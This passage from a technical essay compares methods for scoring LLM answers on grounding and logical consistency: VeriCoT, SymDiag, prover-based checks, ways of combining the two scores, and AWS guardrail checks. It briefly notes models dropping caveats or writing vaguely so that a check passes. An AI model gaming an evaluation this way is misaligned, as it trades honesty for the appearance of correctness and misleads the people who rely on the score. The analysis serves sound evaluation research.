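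Feng and colleagues give a real case for each label. In the "ungrounded" case, a puzzle about animals, the model correctly concluded that the mouse visits the rabbit, but one of its steps claimed that the only animal that ate another was the mouse, which ate the tiger. This was false, because the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT had not collected that sentence as a premise, so it called the step ungrounded instead of contradictory. The choice between the two labels thus depends partly on what the LLM happens to look up.

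The contradictory case was about delivering drugs through connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes. The model wrote that the pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and later that they admit large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, so the two claims contradicted each other. A reader without that background could easily miss the contradiction.

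The untranslatable case came from tax law. The model had written that "there might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's notation cannot express "might". When the model received the error message, it deleted the remark and the answer passed.

### What a pass tells an evaluator

VeriCoT passes an answer only if every step passes. Feng and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three datasets: ProofWriter (puzzles with simple facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts), and SARA (questions about US tax law). "Precision" here is the share of passed answers whose final conclusion was correct, so it does not measure how often the reasoning was valid. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

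| Dataset | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on answers that did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

A pass is strong evidence that the conclusion is right on ProofWriter, but it adds little on BioASQ. Only about 86 of the 340 BioASQ answers passed, so a gap of four percentage points could be due to chance. The gap for tax law is about eight points, but that too rests on only about 56 passing answers. Most of the answers that failed in these two fields still reached the right conclusion. A low L on such material may reflect poor reasoning, text that was hard to translate, or the LLM's failure to find the right premises.

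Letting the model use VeriCoT's error messages to revise its answers raised the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but accuracy changed by less than two points on each dataset and fell on ProofWriter. The revised reasoning may still have been better.

### Rejecting invented premises

Ordinary writing leaves out most of its premises, so the check has to supply them. When Feng and colleagues turned off the part of their system that does this, the pass rates dropped to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. But an LLM searching for premises that would make a step follow can also make them up. In their example, it might supply the premise that the sky is purple. The solver would accept this unless something on the list contradicted it, because a solver checks only the logical relations between formulas. The LLM could even return the step itself as a premise, as it did, harmlessly, with the first step about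 Charlie.

VeriCoT therefore has an optional LLM judge, which checks that the document supports the premises attributed to it and that common-sense premises are acceptable in context. Depending on the dataset, the judge approved 87% to 96% of the document premises and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones. On tax law, it rejected about one common-sense premise in six. Adding the judge's comments to the error messages made little difference to how well the model revised its answers, but the judge matters more for a score, because one invented premise can turn a failed step into a pass.

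With the judge included, L no longer tests only logic, because an evaluator also computes G by checking premises against a document. Because VeriCoT can take premises from the source document, it could accept the earlier faulty inference that ward A is surgical because it has a pharmacy. VeriCoT tests whether the available material can support a step, which is more lenient than testing whether the answer's own argument supports it. An evaluator can apply the stricter test by allowing common-sense premises but taking all others from the answer.

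How much it helps to recheck the premises depends on the model. In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an LLM extracts facts and rules from a source and a program derives the answer from them. They point out that a valid derivation from a misread source is just as wrong as made-up reasoning. On questions about contracts, they compared two extractions by the same model, then had an LLM recheck the facts behind each answer on which the two agreed. With DeepSeek, the recheck withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had passed the comparison, but also 51 correct ones. With Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. The rechecking model can make the same mistake that caused the error, so an evaluator should test it on hand-labelled premises before relying on it.

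CPUNeSy's design also includes a safeguard that needs no judge. It fixes in advance which kinds of statement can be source facts and excludes anything the rules are supposed to derive, so an LLM cannot supply the conclusion as a premise. This works for contracts or benefit rules, where the evaluator knows the vocabulary beforehand, but is hard to apply to open-ended answers.

### Steps that cannot be formalised

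Suppose an answer has ten steps. Five pass, one fails, and the translator cannot formalise the other four. The evaluator has three options:

| Treatment of the four untranslatable steps | Calculation | L |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5 ÷ 10 | 0.50 |
| Omit them | 5 ÷ 6 | 0.83 |
| Leave them unknown | 5 ÷ 10 to 9 ÷ 10 | 0.50 to 0.90 |

Coverage, the share of steps that the check managed to formalise and test, is 6/10 in every case.

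Counting the unknown steps as failures penalizes language that the notation cannot express, including sensible caveats like the one about jurisdiction. A model trained on such a score will drop its caveats. Omitting the unknown steps from the score instead rewards vagueness. If the writer worded the one failed step too vaguely to be translated, L would rise from 0.83 to 5/5 = 1, while coverage would fall to 0.5. Omission also assumes that the untested steps are about as good as the tested ones. That is unlikely, since complicated or loosely worded steps are harder to translate and probably also more likely to be wrong.

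The range requires no such assumption. Although it is wide, it is enough for some decisions. Whatever the results for the unknown steps, this answer would meet a pass mark of 0.45 and miss one of 0.95. With a pass mark of 0.75, someone has to read the four unknown steps to decide. An evaluator who must publish a single value should choose in advance how to score unknown steps and report coverage beside the value.

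Whether unanswered questions count as errors can change which system looks best. On a set of medical calculations, CPUNeSy with DeepSeek answered 66.6% of the questions and got 95.2% of those right. If the unanswered questions count as errors, its accuracy is 63.5%, below the 71.5% that DeepSeek achieved with step-by-step reasoning alone.

### SymDiag's check on translation

Coverage reveals only the translations that visibly fail. A translator can also produce a syntactically valid formula that means something different from the sentence, and the solver then checks the wrong claim. This formalisation error can make a bad step pass or a good one fail. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove that a formula follows from its premises, but cannot guarantee that the formula matches the text.

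*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch these errors by translating each reasoning trace into a program twice. The first translation follows the trace's wording. For the second, an LLM first restates each step more strictly and spells out its hidden assumptions. The Self-Auditor then compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two programs. If they differ widely, it attributes the error to the translation. It does the same if an apparent failure disappears after a small rewrite that is compatible with the text, such as renaming a variable. Only translations that pass these checks go to the solver, which looks for contradictions and steps that don't follow. When a step doesn't follow, the solver can produce a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the step is false. Anyone who doubts the verdict can inspect the counterexample.

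Before any auditing, 53.4% of cases passed and 20.1% had translation errors. Repeated rounds of feedback removed nearly all of the translation errors and raised the pass rate to 81.4%. These figures measure how often the pipeline ran without an error, not how many of the rewritten programs matched the original text. Cui and colleagues also tested the complete system on 240 human-checked reasoning traces. It separated sound traces from flawed ones with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 70.7 out of 100. This was the best result among the methods compared, but the system still made many mistakes.

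Two translations help most when their errors are independent. If the same LLM misreads a sentence the same way twice, the two programs will agree. This happened on the contract questions, where 252 of DeepSeek's wrong answers passed a comparison of two extractions. SymDiag's restatement step should make identical errors less likely, because the second translation starts from different wording.

### The hybrid prover

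Another system treats failed steps much more leniently. In *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), an LLM decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given some premises, and lists the steps of its argument. For each step, it must name the premises or earlier steps that support it. The system then translates each step into logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 tries to prove it using only the support the LLM named. The system drops any step it can't formalise or prove, and never counts it against the LLM. If the LLM's verdict was "uncertain", Prover9 then tries to settle the question using the original premises and the proved steps.

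This leniency makes sense for answering questions, because a proof may fail due to a translation error. SymDiag does extra work to find the cause of a failure, which a system that only needs some reliable steps can skip. But an evaluator can't use the same rule to compute L, because dropping every unproved step leaves only proved ones, so L is always 1. In the ten-step example, the rule would drop the failed step along with the four untranslatable ones.

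The share of all proposed steps that the prover accepts is more informative. It counts both failed and untranslatable steps as zero, so it would be 0.50 for that example. Canoğlu and Qara found that the LLM's own verdicts were more accurate when the prover accepted every step than when it accepted only some:

| Dataset | Accuracy, some steps proved | Accuracy, all steps proved |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (puzzles written by experts) | 78.5% | 87.4% |
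| ProofWriter | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| ProverQA (long chains of reasoning) | 57.1% | 65.3% |

So the share can serve as a warning sign even without labelled answers. On ProverQA, however, a third of the verdicts were wrong even when every step was proved. The model often took several sound steps but stopped too early and called the question uncertain, so L can be high even when the argument is unfinished.

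A model's writing style also affects the share. The prover rejected 2.8% of steps that applied a single "if ... then" rule, but 21.5% of steps that combined several inferences and 28.7% of those that restated a claim in other words. Two answers with the same argument could therefore get different scores because one spells out more of its steps. Some rejected steps rely on assumptions most readers would accept. One model inferred that Beijing is not in southern China from the premise that it is in northern China. The prover rejected this step because no premise ruled out a city being in both. VeriCoT could have supplied the missing premise as common sense.

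The check also needs a rule for steps that depend on a rejected one. In a FOLIO puzzle about restaurants, the model took seven steps to show that Subway does not get many negative reviews. The prover rejected two of them because no premise stated that Subway is a restaurant. It accepted the other five, so the share of accepted steps was 5/7 = 0.71. But three of those five depended directly or indirectly on the rejected steps. If a step counts only when every step it depends on has also passed, the share falls to 2/7 = 0.29. The first share reflects how many separate inferences were faulty, and the second reflects how much of the argument remains supported. On FOLIO, 12.8% of the accepted steps followed from their named support only if a rejected step was true.

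The most dangerous translation errors were those that made the premises contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. The prover gave definite answers to 378 questions that the LLM had labelled uncertain. Of these answers, 52 were wrong, and 41 of those came from formalised premises that were contradictory. One puzzle stated that everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves. The author meant one or the other but not both. The translator allowed both, which implied that a character called Michelle could express herself and so contradicted another premise. The prover then used the contradiction to derive that Michelle was creative, although the original premises entailed that she was not.

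In an L score, the same mistake would make every later step pass. The evaluator can prevent this by first checking that the premises are consistent and, if they aren't, recording the affected steps as untested. On ProverQA, this would have raised the precision of the prover's new answers from 78.4% to 96.4%, but lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points, because 27 of the answers "proved" from contradictory premises happened to be right.

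## Combining the two scores

Anyone who combines G and L into one number has to decide how much a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. This is called compensation, and the common rules differ mainly in how much of it they allow.

Suppose three models each write a report on ward A from the hospital's records. Each report makes ten claims, and five of the evaluator's rules apply to it.

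| Answer | Faults | G | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, contradictory | Nine claims match the records and describe a surgical ward with male patients and no delivery rooms. The tenth calls it a maternity ward, which breaks three rules. | 9/10 = 0.9 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 2, fiction | Four claims match the records. The model invented the other six, but nothing in the report clashes. | 4/10 = 0.4 | 5/5 = 1.0 |
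| 3, sound | Two small details lack support, and one step does not follow. | 8/10 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

An evaluator could combine these scores in any of the following ways or leave them separate. The weight w is the share given to grounding, which is 0.5 here.

| Rule | Formula | Contradictory | Fiction | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | wG + (1 − w)L | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Weighted geometric mean | G^w × L^(1 − w) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
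| Product | G × L | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Minimum | the smaller of G and L | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gate | reject unless G and L are both at least 0.7 | rejected | rejected | passes |
| Two numbers | report G and L | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.4, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.8 |

The sound answer scores best under every rule that ranks the three answers at these settings. Different weights, or an error in measuring L, can change this result.

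### The weighted average and its break-even weights

With an average, a gain on one score offsets a loss on the other at a fixed rate. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) call this full compensation in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*. In their example, a country that scores 0.5 on two indicators gets the same average as one that scores 1.0 and 0.0. By the same algebra, a report with flawless logic but no supported claims would get 0.5 at equal weights.

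For the three reports, the average depends on w as follows:

contradictory = 0.4 + 0.5w

fiction = 1 − 0.6w

sound = 0.8

The fiction and the sound answer score the same when 1 − 0.6w = 0.8, which gives w = 1/3. The contradictory answer and the sound answer score the same at w = 0.8. The sound answer therefore scores highest only when w is between 1/3 and 0.8. The fiction scores highest below that range, and the contradictory answer scores highest above it.

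Under a weighted average, some balanced answers cannot rank first at any weight. The contradictory answer and the fiction both score 0.67 at w = 6/11, and at every other weight one of them scores higher than that. A report with 0.65 on both G and L scores 0.65 at every weight, so it always loses to at least one of them, although it has no weakness as serious as either of theirs.

The effect of each error on the combined score also depends on the number of claims and rules, not just on the weight. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that putting two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make a rise of 0.05 equally valuable on both. G is based on claims and L on rules. With ten claims, five rules and w = 0.5, an unsupported claim lowers the combined score by 0.05 and a broken rule lowers it by 0.10. The maternity claim lowers it by 0.35 because it lacks support and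 also breaks three rules. In a report with twenty claims and two applicable rules, a broken rule would lower the score ten times as much as an unsupported claim, even though the weights would still be equal.

Some published metrics leave such choices to the user. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), for example, averages six scores and offers seven preset weightings. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, avoid weights by simply adding. Their system, RACE, asks a model the same question several times and adds four signals, each of which is meant to rise when the main answer is more likely to be wrong:

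- how strongly the sampled reasoning contradicts the steps of the main reasoning
- how much the sampled answers differ in meaning
- how uncertain a language model is about the sampled answers when it reads the main reasoning
- what share of the names and other entities in the full reasoning is missing from a condensed version

None of these compares a claim with outside evidence, so RACE has no grounding score. It mostly measures agreement between repeated samples, which L leaves out.

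Wang and colleagues tested RACE on question-answering datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 50%. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, the sum of RACE's four signals reached 77.6%, compared with 75.0% for the best single signal. But for the 14-billion-parameter version, agreement between reasoning samples scored 79.8% alone and 79.7% with the other three signals added.

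An unweighted sum can also perform worse than one of its parts alone if the other part is noisy. The researchers tried adding a crude comparison of the uncondensed reasoning to an existing measure of disagreement between answers. This lowered AUROC in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, it fell from 82.1% to 52.9%, close to guessing. Adding L to a good G carries the same risk if the rule check often mistranslates sentences.

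Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Two of RACE's signals are entropies, which measure uncertainty and can exceed 1, while the other two signals cannot. A signal that varies more from answer to answer has more effect on the ranking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the weights to the task might improve detection.

### Geometric mean, product and minimum

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the generalised mean. For G and L, the formula that da Silva Vieira and colleagues give becomes:

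M = (wG^p + (1 − w)L^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which F1 scores use, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lower of the two scores. The lower p is, the less a high score can make up for a low one.

The exchange rate between the two scores shows why. To offset a small fall in L, G has to rise by that amount multiplied by:

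((1 − w) ÷ w) × (G ÷ L)^(1 − p)

With equal weights and p = 1, a fall in L can always be offset by an equal rise in G. With the geometric mean, the rise needed depends on how unbalanced the two scores already are. It equals the fall in L for the sound answer, but is 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 times the fall for the contradictory answer, so G would have to rise by about 0.02 to make up for a fall of 0.01 in L. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call this partial compensation.

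In the example, a lower p widens the range of weights for which the sound answer wins:

| Rule | Fiction wins | Sound answer wins | Contradictory answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (p = 1) | w below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.80 | w above 0.80 |
| Weighted geometric mean (p → 0) | w below 0.24 | 0.24 to 0.85 | w above 0.85 |
| Weighted harmonic mean (p = −1) | w below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.90 | w above 0.90 |

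The balanced report, with 0.65 on both scores, can rank first under the geometric mean but not under an average. It ranks first when w is near 0.53, where the other two reports score only about 0.61.

The choice of weight still matters, because a small change can alter which model ranks first. *DialFork* (2026), which tests how well models locate procedural errors in conversations, uses a weighted geometric mean of four scores. Two measure how accurately a model locates errors and have weights of 0.35 each. The other two measure coverage and have weights of 0.15 each. The three best models finished within 1.8 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Llama-3.3-70B came first with these weights and with equal ones, but Gemma4-31B came first when the accuracy weights were raised to 0.40 and the coverage weights lowered to 0.10.

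A geometric mean also drops to zero if either score is zero. This is appropriate for a report that is entirely invented, but L can easily reach zero when few rules apply. The earlier hospital answer that wrongly inferred that ward A was surgical had three supported claims but broke the only rule that applied. Its average would be 0.5 and its geometric mean 0. A single mistranslated step could also reduce a good answer's geometric mean to zero. An evaluator can prevent this by withholding the composite when too few rules apply.

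The product ranks reports in the same order as the geometric mean with equal weights, because it is the square of that mean. But its values are lower, so the pass mark has to depend on which rule is used. A report with 0.8 on both scores gets 0.8 from the means and 0.64 from the product, so with a pass mark of 0.7 it would pass under the means and fail under the product.

With the minimum, a high score can't compensate for a low one. The contradictory answer and the fiction rank equally because the weaker score of each is 0.4. If the contradictory answer lost four more supported claims, its G would fall to 0.5 but its minimum would still be 0.4. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which applies this family of means to scores for general ability, says the minimum is often impractical partly because of this insensitivity. It recommends computing the mean for a range of p instead. With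 equal weights, as p goes from 1 to 0 to −1, the contradictory answer gets 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, and the fiction gets 0.70, 0.63 and 0.57. The sound answer stays at 0.80. A reader can tell from a steep fall that one score is much lower than the other, but not which one.

### Gates and caps

A gate rejects an answer, or sets its score to zero, if a component score falls below a threshold. The evaluator can then use any rule to rank the remaining answers.

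A gate on one component does not exclude answers that score low on the other. If the evaluator sets a floor of 0.5 for L and none for G, the contradictory answer fails and the fiction passes. A floor on G alone has the opposite result. With a floor of 0.7 on both, only the sound answer passes, and with a floor of 0.85, all three fail.

Thresholds also let a small difference in score decide whether an answer passes. In a ten-claim report, one extra unsupported claim can lower G from 0.7 to 0.6 and turn a pass into a rejection. The grounding checkers described earlier often disagree about more than one claim in ten, so an answer close to the threshold may pass or fail depending on which checker the evaluator chose.

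*MISID* (2026), a dataset of conversations from games in which players deceive each other, uses a milder method, a cap, for some of its reasoning scores. An LLM judge rates how well a model's explanation covers the key facts and how consistent it is with a reference line of reasoning, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. If the model explains a player's hidden intentions but has got the underlying determination wrong, the score cannot exceed a fixed limit. The cap is meant to stop a fluent argument that is detached from the facts from earning a high mark. The weighted sum is unusually close to a composite of G and L, but its consistency part checks agreement with the reference, not whether the explanation contradicts itself.

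An evaluator could adapt this by capping the composite at 0.5 whenever G is below 0.5. With equal weights, the cap would lower the fiction's score from 0.70 to 0.50, below that of the contradictory answer. Unlike a gate that sets scores to zero, a cap can preserve differences between bad answers that score below the limit, which is useful for checking whether a model is improving.

### When L itself is wrong

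All of these rules assume that both inputs are correct. If the translator mistranslates one premise in the sound answer, and two good steps depend on it, the solver rejects both steps and L falls from 4/5 to 2/5.

The sound answer now has scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the contradictory one still has 0.9 and 0.4. The contradictory answer is better on grounding and equal on consistency. Any rule that rewards both scores must therefore rank it at least as high, whatever the weight. With equal weights, the average goes from putting the sound answer first to putting it last:

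| Rule | Contradictory | Fiction | Sound, after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, w = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Weighted geometric mean, w = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gate at 0.7 | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The evaluator has to catch the problem before combining the scores. If a second translation conflicts with the first, the evaluator can mark the two affected steps as untested. L then lies between 0.4 and 0.8, with coverage of 3/5, and the average lies between 0.60 and 0.80. The scores of the other two answers fall inside that range, so the evaluator knows the ranking is unsettled and someone should read those two steps. If both translations contain the same mistake, the evaluator can't detect it from the scores.

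### Rejecting any answer with a contradiction

The strictest gate rejects an answer if any two of its claims contradict each other. This is narrower than requiring L = 1, because L also falls when a step does not follow, even without a contradiction. Evaluators who want this gate should count contradictions separately.

One reason to be strict is that small risks add up. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty claims it is 36%. Each claim is still very likely to be true, but someone who needs the whole ten-claim answer to be right, such as a nurse following a ten-step dosing calculation, faces about a 40% risk of a false claim. The claims in one answer are rarely independent, since one misunderstanding can make several of them false. Without independence, the chance that all ten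 are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

If two claims in an answer contradict each other, at least one must be false, so the contradiction shows an error without any evidence. It also undermines whatever the answer infers from those claims.

The case against combining the two scores starts from a philosophical puzzle in *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965). A writer believes every statement in a new book. Readers have found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer says in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each belief seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true together.

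Suppose a model writes ten claims and adds, "At least one of these claims is false." If exactly one claim is false, the eleven statements are inconsistent, yet ten of them (91%) are true. With a hundred independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the warning has a 99.4% chance of being true. A strict consistency gate would reject the answer with the warning and might accept it without, although removing the warning makes the answer less honest and corrects no errors.

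Makinson's tentative solution was that each of the writer's beliefs is rational but the collection is not, so the writer ought to change the collection. He called this implication "perhaps unwelcome". Later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) accepts that it can be rational to hold inconsistent beliefs and proposes criteria for when to keep them. He also treats joining separate conclusions into one as a "lossy" step, as in the fall from 95% for each claim to 60% for all ten.

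Few model answers contain a literal preface paradox. The usual caveat, that an answer *may* contain errors, contradicts nothing. The contradictory report on ward A is more typical, with nine supported claims and one bad one, the maternity claim. If the evaluator deletes that claim, G rises to 9/9. L also rises to 3/3, because the two rules about maternity wards no longer apply and the answer satisfies the other three. Rejecting the whole report would discard nine correct claims because of one sentence.

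There is also a practical objection to strictness, since the calculation that favours it applies to the checker's mistakes too. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of good claims, independently of one another, it will flag about 40% of flawless ten-claim answers and a larger share of longer ones.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, report results for a related, strict rule. Their system, HallDetect, splits a response into claims and compares each claim with source passages of five different sizes. A classifier estimates the probability that each passage entails the claim and the probability that it contradicts the claim. The claim's score is the highest entailment probability minus the highest contradiction probability. The response's hallucination score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores. If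 any claim scores zero or less, the hallucination score is 1, whatever the other claims score.

This tests whether a source supports or contradicts the response's claims. It does not compare the claims with each other, so it is a strict way of aggregating grounding and has no equivalent of L.

The researchers compared HallDetect with a check that gave the same classifier the whole document and response at once. They used QAGS, a set of news summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. HallDetect's range comes from using three different models to extract the claims.

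| Method | Flawed summaries it caught (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-document check | 52% | 83% |
| HallDetect | 96% to 100% | 58% to 64% |

HallDetect missed almost no errors, but around four in ten of its flags were false alarms. On TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries, nearly four in five were. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the strict cutoff, because HallDetect also split the response into claims and the source into pieces, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test these changes separately. They argue that accepting more false alarms to miss fewer errors suits auditing, where missing an error is worse than checking a good answer.

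The cutoff is fragile for claims that the source does not mention. Their probabilities of entailment and contradiction are both near zero, so the difference is too. Suppose a response has nine claims that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.01. The geometric mean is 0.57, so the hallucination score is 0.43, and the response passes because this is below HallDetect's threshold of 0.5. If the last claim scored −0.01 instead, the hallucination score would be 1. Random variation in the classifier can cause this change.

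### Removing claims instead of rejecting answers

Deleting the maternity claim was easy because the records showed which side of the contradiction was wrong, which logic alone could not have done. An evaluator who keeps the labels for individual claims can use G to decide which claims to delete and L to work out which others must be deleted as a result.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, filter answers in this way. They call an answer coherently factual if a reader could deduce each claim from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. This combines grounding and validity into one requirement for each claim, so there is no weight to choose. Because premises can come from the accepted knowledge as well as from the answer, the requirement is as lenient as VeriCoT's when a bad inference reaches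 a known fact.

In one of their examples, the model has to find two unknown coordinates, p and q, of points on a straight line and add them. It correctly works out that p is 8, but an arithmetic mistake gives it −16.5 for q instead of −21.5, so its total is wrong too. An earlier method, which judges each claim alone, removes both wrong claims. But it also removes a correct equation for the slope, which the next step refers to. The remaining claims are all true, but a reader can no longer follow the reasoning.

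Rubin-Toles and colleagues avoid this in several stages. GPT-4o first maps which claims depend on which. Each claim then gets a risk score, based on how rarely it appears in five other answers to the same question. The method removes claims above a risk threshold, along with any claim that depends on a removed one. The researchers use conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to set the threshold on answers that people had labelled. The technique guarantees that a chosen share of filtered answers, such as 90%, will be coherently factual, provided that new questions resemble the labelled ones.

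On competition mathematics problems, the method kept close to 80% of the original claims when 90% of the filtered answers met the definition, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% of the answers did. An answer fails if it contains even one bad claim. The ten-claim calculation used the same strict standard, but this method shortens answers instead of rejecting them.

The filtered answers were also useful as drafts. GPT's original answers had an error rate of 28%. When the researchers gave the model a filtered answer and asked it to fill in the gaps, the error rate fell to 10% at the strictest setting. With drafts from the earlier method, which ignores dependencies and so can keep a claim without the steps that lead to it, the error rate fell only to 26%.

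Filtering removes some true claims, and an answer without errors can be incomplete. At the 90% setting, 64% of the error-free filtered answers still contained a correct final answer. The method also requires text structured as an argument. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to map dependencies in biographies, the results made no sense, because facts about a person's life mostly do not follow from one another. GPT-4o also had difficulty with long chains of reasoning.

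### Keeping the two tests separate

The last option is to report G and L separately. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* bases this choice on whether success on one component can excuse failure on the other for the use in question. In its legal example, skill with numbers does not make up for an untraceable citation.

Reporting the two scores separately keeps information that every composite loses, but it does not always produce a ranking. For example, none of the three reports on ward A beats another on both scores. Someone who has to choose one of them must still decide how to trade grounding against consistency, and may do so less openly than if they used a formula.

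Deciding what to do with a single answer does not require a ranking. Amazon Web Services sells the two kinds of test as separate parts of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for model output, and developers can use either or both.

The first part is a contextual grounding check. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, it gives a response one score for support from a source and another for relevance to the user's question. Each score has its own threshold. If both are 0.7, the system can block any response that scores below 0.7 on either. Neither G nor L measures relevance to the question.

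The grounding check comes in two versions, which treat reasoning differently. The Classic version lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. It would mark down the conclusion that ward A has a pharmacy if the source said only that ward A is surgical and that every surgical ward has one. The Standard version supports responses that contain reasoning. The two versions can score the same response differently, so AWS advises developers who switch to retest their thresholds.

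The second part, Automated Reasoning checks, tests a response against formal rules. AWS made it generally available in August 2025. A developer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the system turns it into rules. One example rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* is that full-time employees who have been there for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave. Several LLMs translate the question and the response into the same notation as the rules, and a solver checks the translation against them. Because the rules come from a document, the solver is largely using logic to test whether the response contradicts a source. It can also detect some contradictions within the text itself, such as a person described as both full-time and part-time.

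The two checks do not share evidence. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* states that the rule check ignores the text that a developer has marked as the grounding source. Nor does the rule check block anything. It returns findings, and the developer's application decides what to do:

| Finding | Meaning | Advice from AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the translated claims. | Send the response. |
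| Satisfiable | The claims are true under some conditions but not others. | Add the missing conditions or ask the user. |
| Invalid | The claims contradict the rules. | Rewrite the response, and block it if rewriting fails. |
| Impossible | The premises or the rules contradict each other. | Ask the user to clarify, or correct the rules. |
| Translation ambiguous | The LLMs disagreed about the meaning. | Ask the user to clarify. |

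If the hospital used this system with its five rules and a grounding threshold of 0.7, the system would block the fiction. The contradictory report would pass the grounding check, but the rule check should return "invalid" or "impossible". The sound report would also pass the grounding check, and its one faulty step would probably be rated "satisfiable", because the conclusion could be true but does not follow. An application that followed AWS's advice would send none of the three unchanged. It would repair the sound report, which is better than rejecting it.

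When a response has several findings, the worst one becomes the overall result. This applies the minimum rule to labels instead of numbers. AWS ranks "translation ambiguous" as worse than "invalid", so if one sentence is ambiguous and another breaks a rule, the overall result is "translation ambiguous". An application should examine every finding, because it could miss a proven error if it reads only the overall result.

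Developers can set how many of the translating LLMs must agree before the solver's verdict counts. A higher setting gives fewer but more reliable findings. A "valid" result covers only what the system translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The system might call this valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake.

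If the system cannot translate anything in a response, AWS says the application can send it without the rule check or use other safeguards. That is reasonable for an off-topic remark, but it also lets a vague answer avoid the check, as it could when L was computed without its untranslatable steps. The check can also fail to run without giving an error, for instance when a developer has not tagged the text correctly, so AWS tells developers to confirm that the usage count in the result is above zero.

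AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy for any particular set of rules. The solver's reasoning is mathematically sound, so the accuracy a developer gets will depend mainly on whether the rules match the document and the translations match the response.

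## What goes wrong when grounding dominates

When grounding has a weight w of 0.9, an answer scores at least 0.9 if all its claims have support, no matter how badly they fit together. Lowering w helps only if some rule in L tests for the fault. Each of the faults below can leave G at or near 1, because the individual claims are true and the error lies in how the answer arranges them or in what it omits.

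### Two people with one name

Wikipedia has articles on two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models to write biographies from Wikipedia passages, and Meta's Llama-13b-chat merged the two into one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. No such man existed, but the paragraph's FActScore, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, is 100% because an article supports each date.

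A perfectly grounded answer cannot contradict itself when the evidence is consistent, but only if each name refers to the same person throughout. Here two men in the evidence share a name, and a reader of the answer would take them for the same person.

To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. On average, 4.6 people shared each name. For each name, a retriever fetched five passages, and the models had to write a biography using only those. The passages came with their article titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models often had enough information to tell the people apart.

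Their metric, D-FActScore, changes how the evaluator checks the claims:

1. **Group the claims.** Claims go together if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they describe the same person.
2. **Choose one article per group.** This is the article that supports the most claims in the group.
3. **Check every claim in the group against that article alone.** The final division is the same as in FActScore.

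One biography of "John Hemming" starts by describing an explorer, then gives him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. It scores 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore. A text that clearly separates two men called Joseph F. Smith, a church president and a congressman, scores 87% on both.

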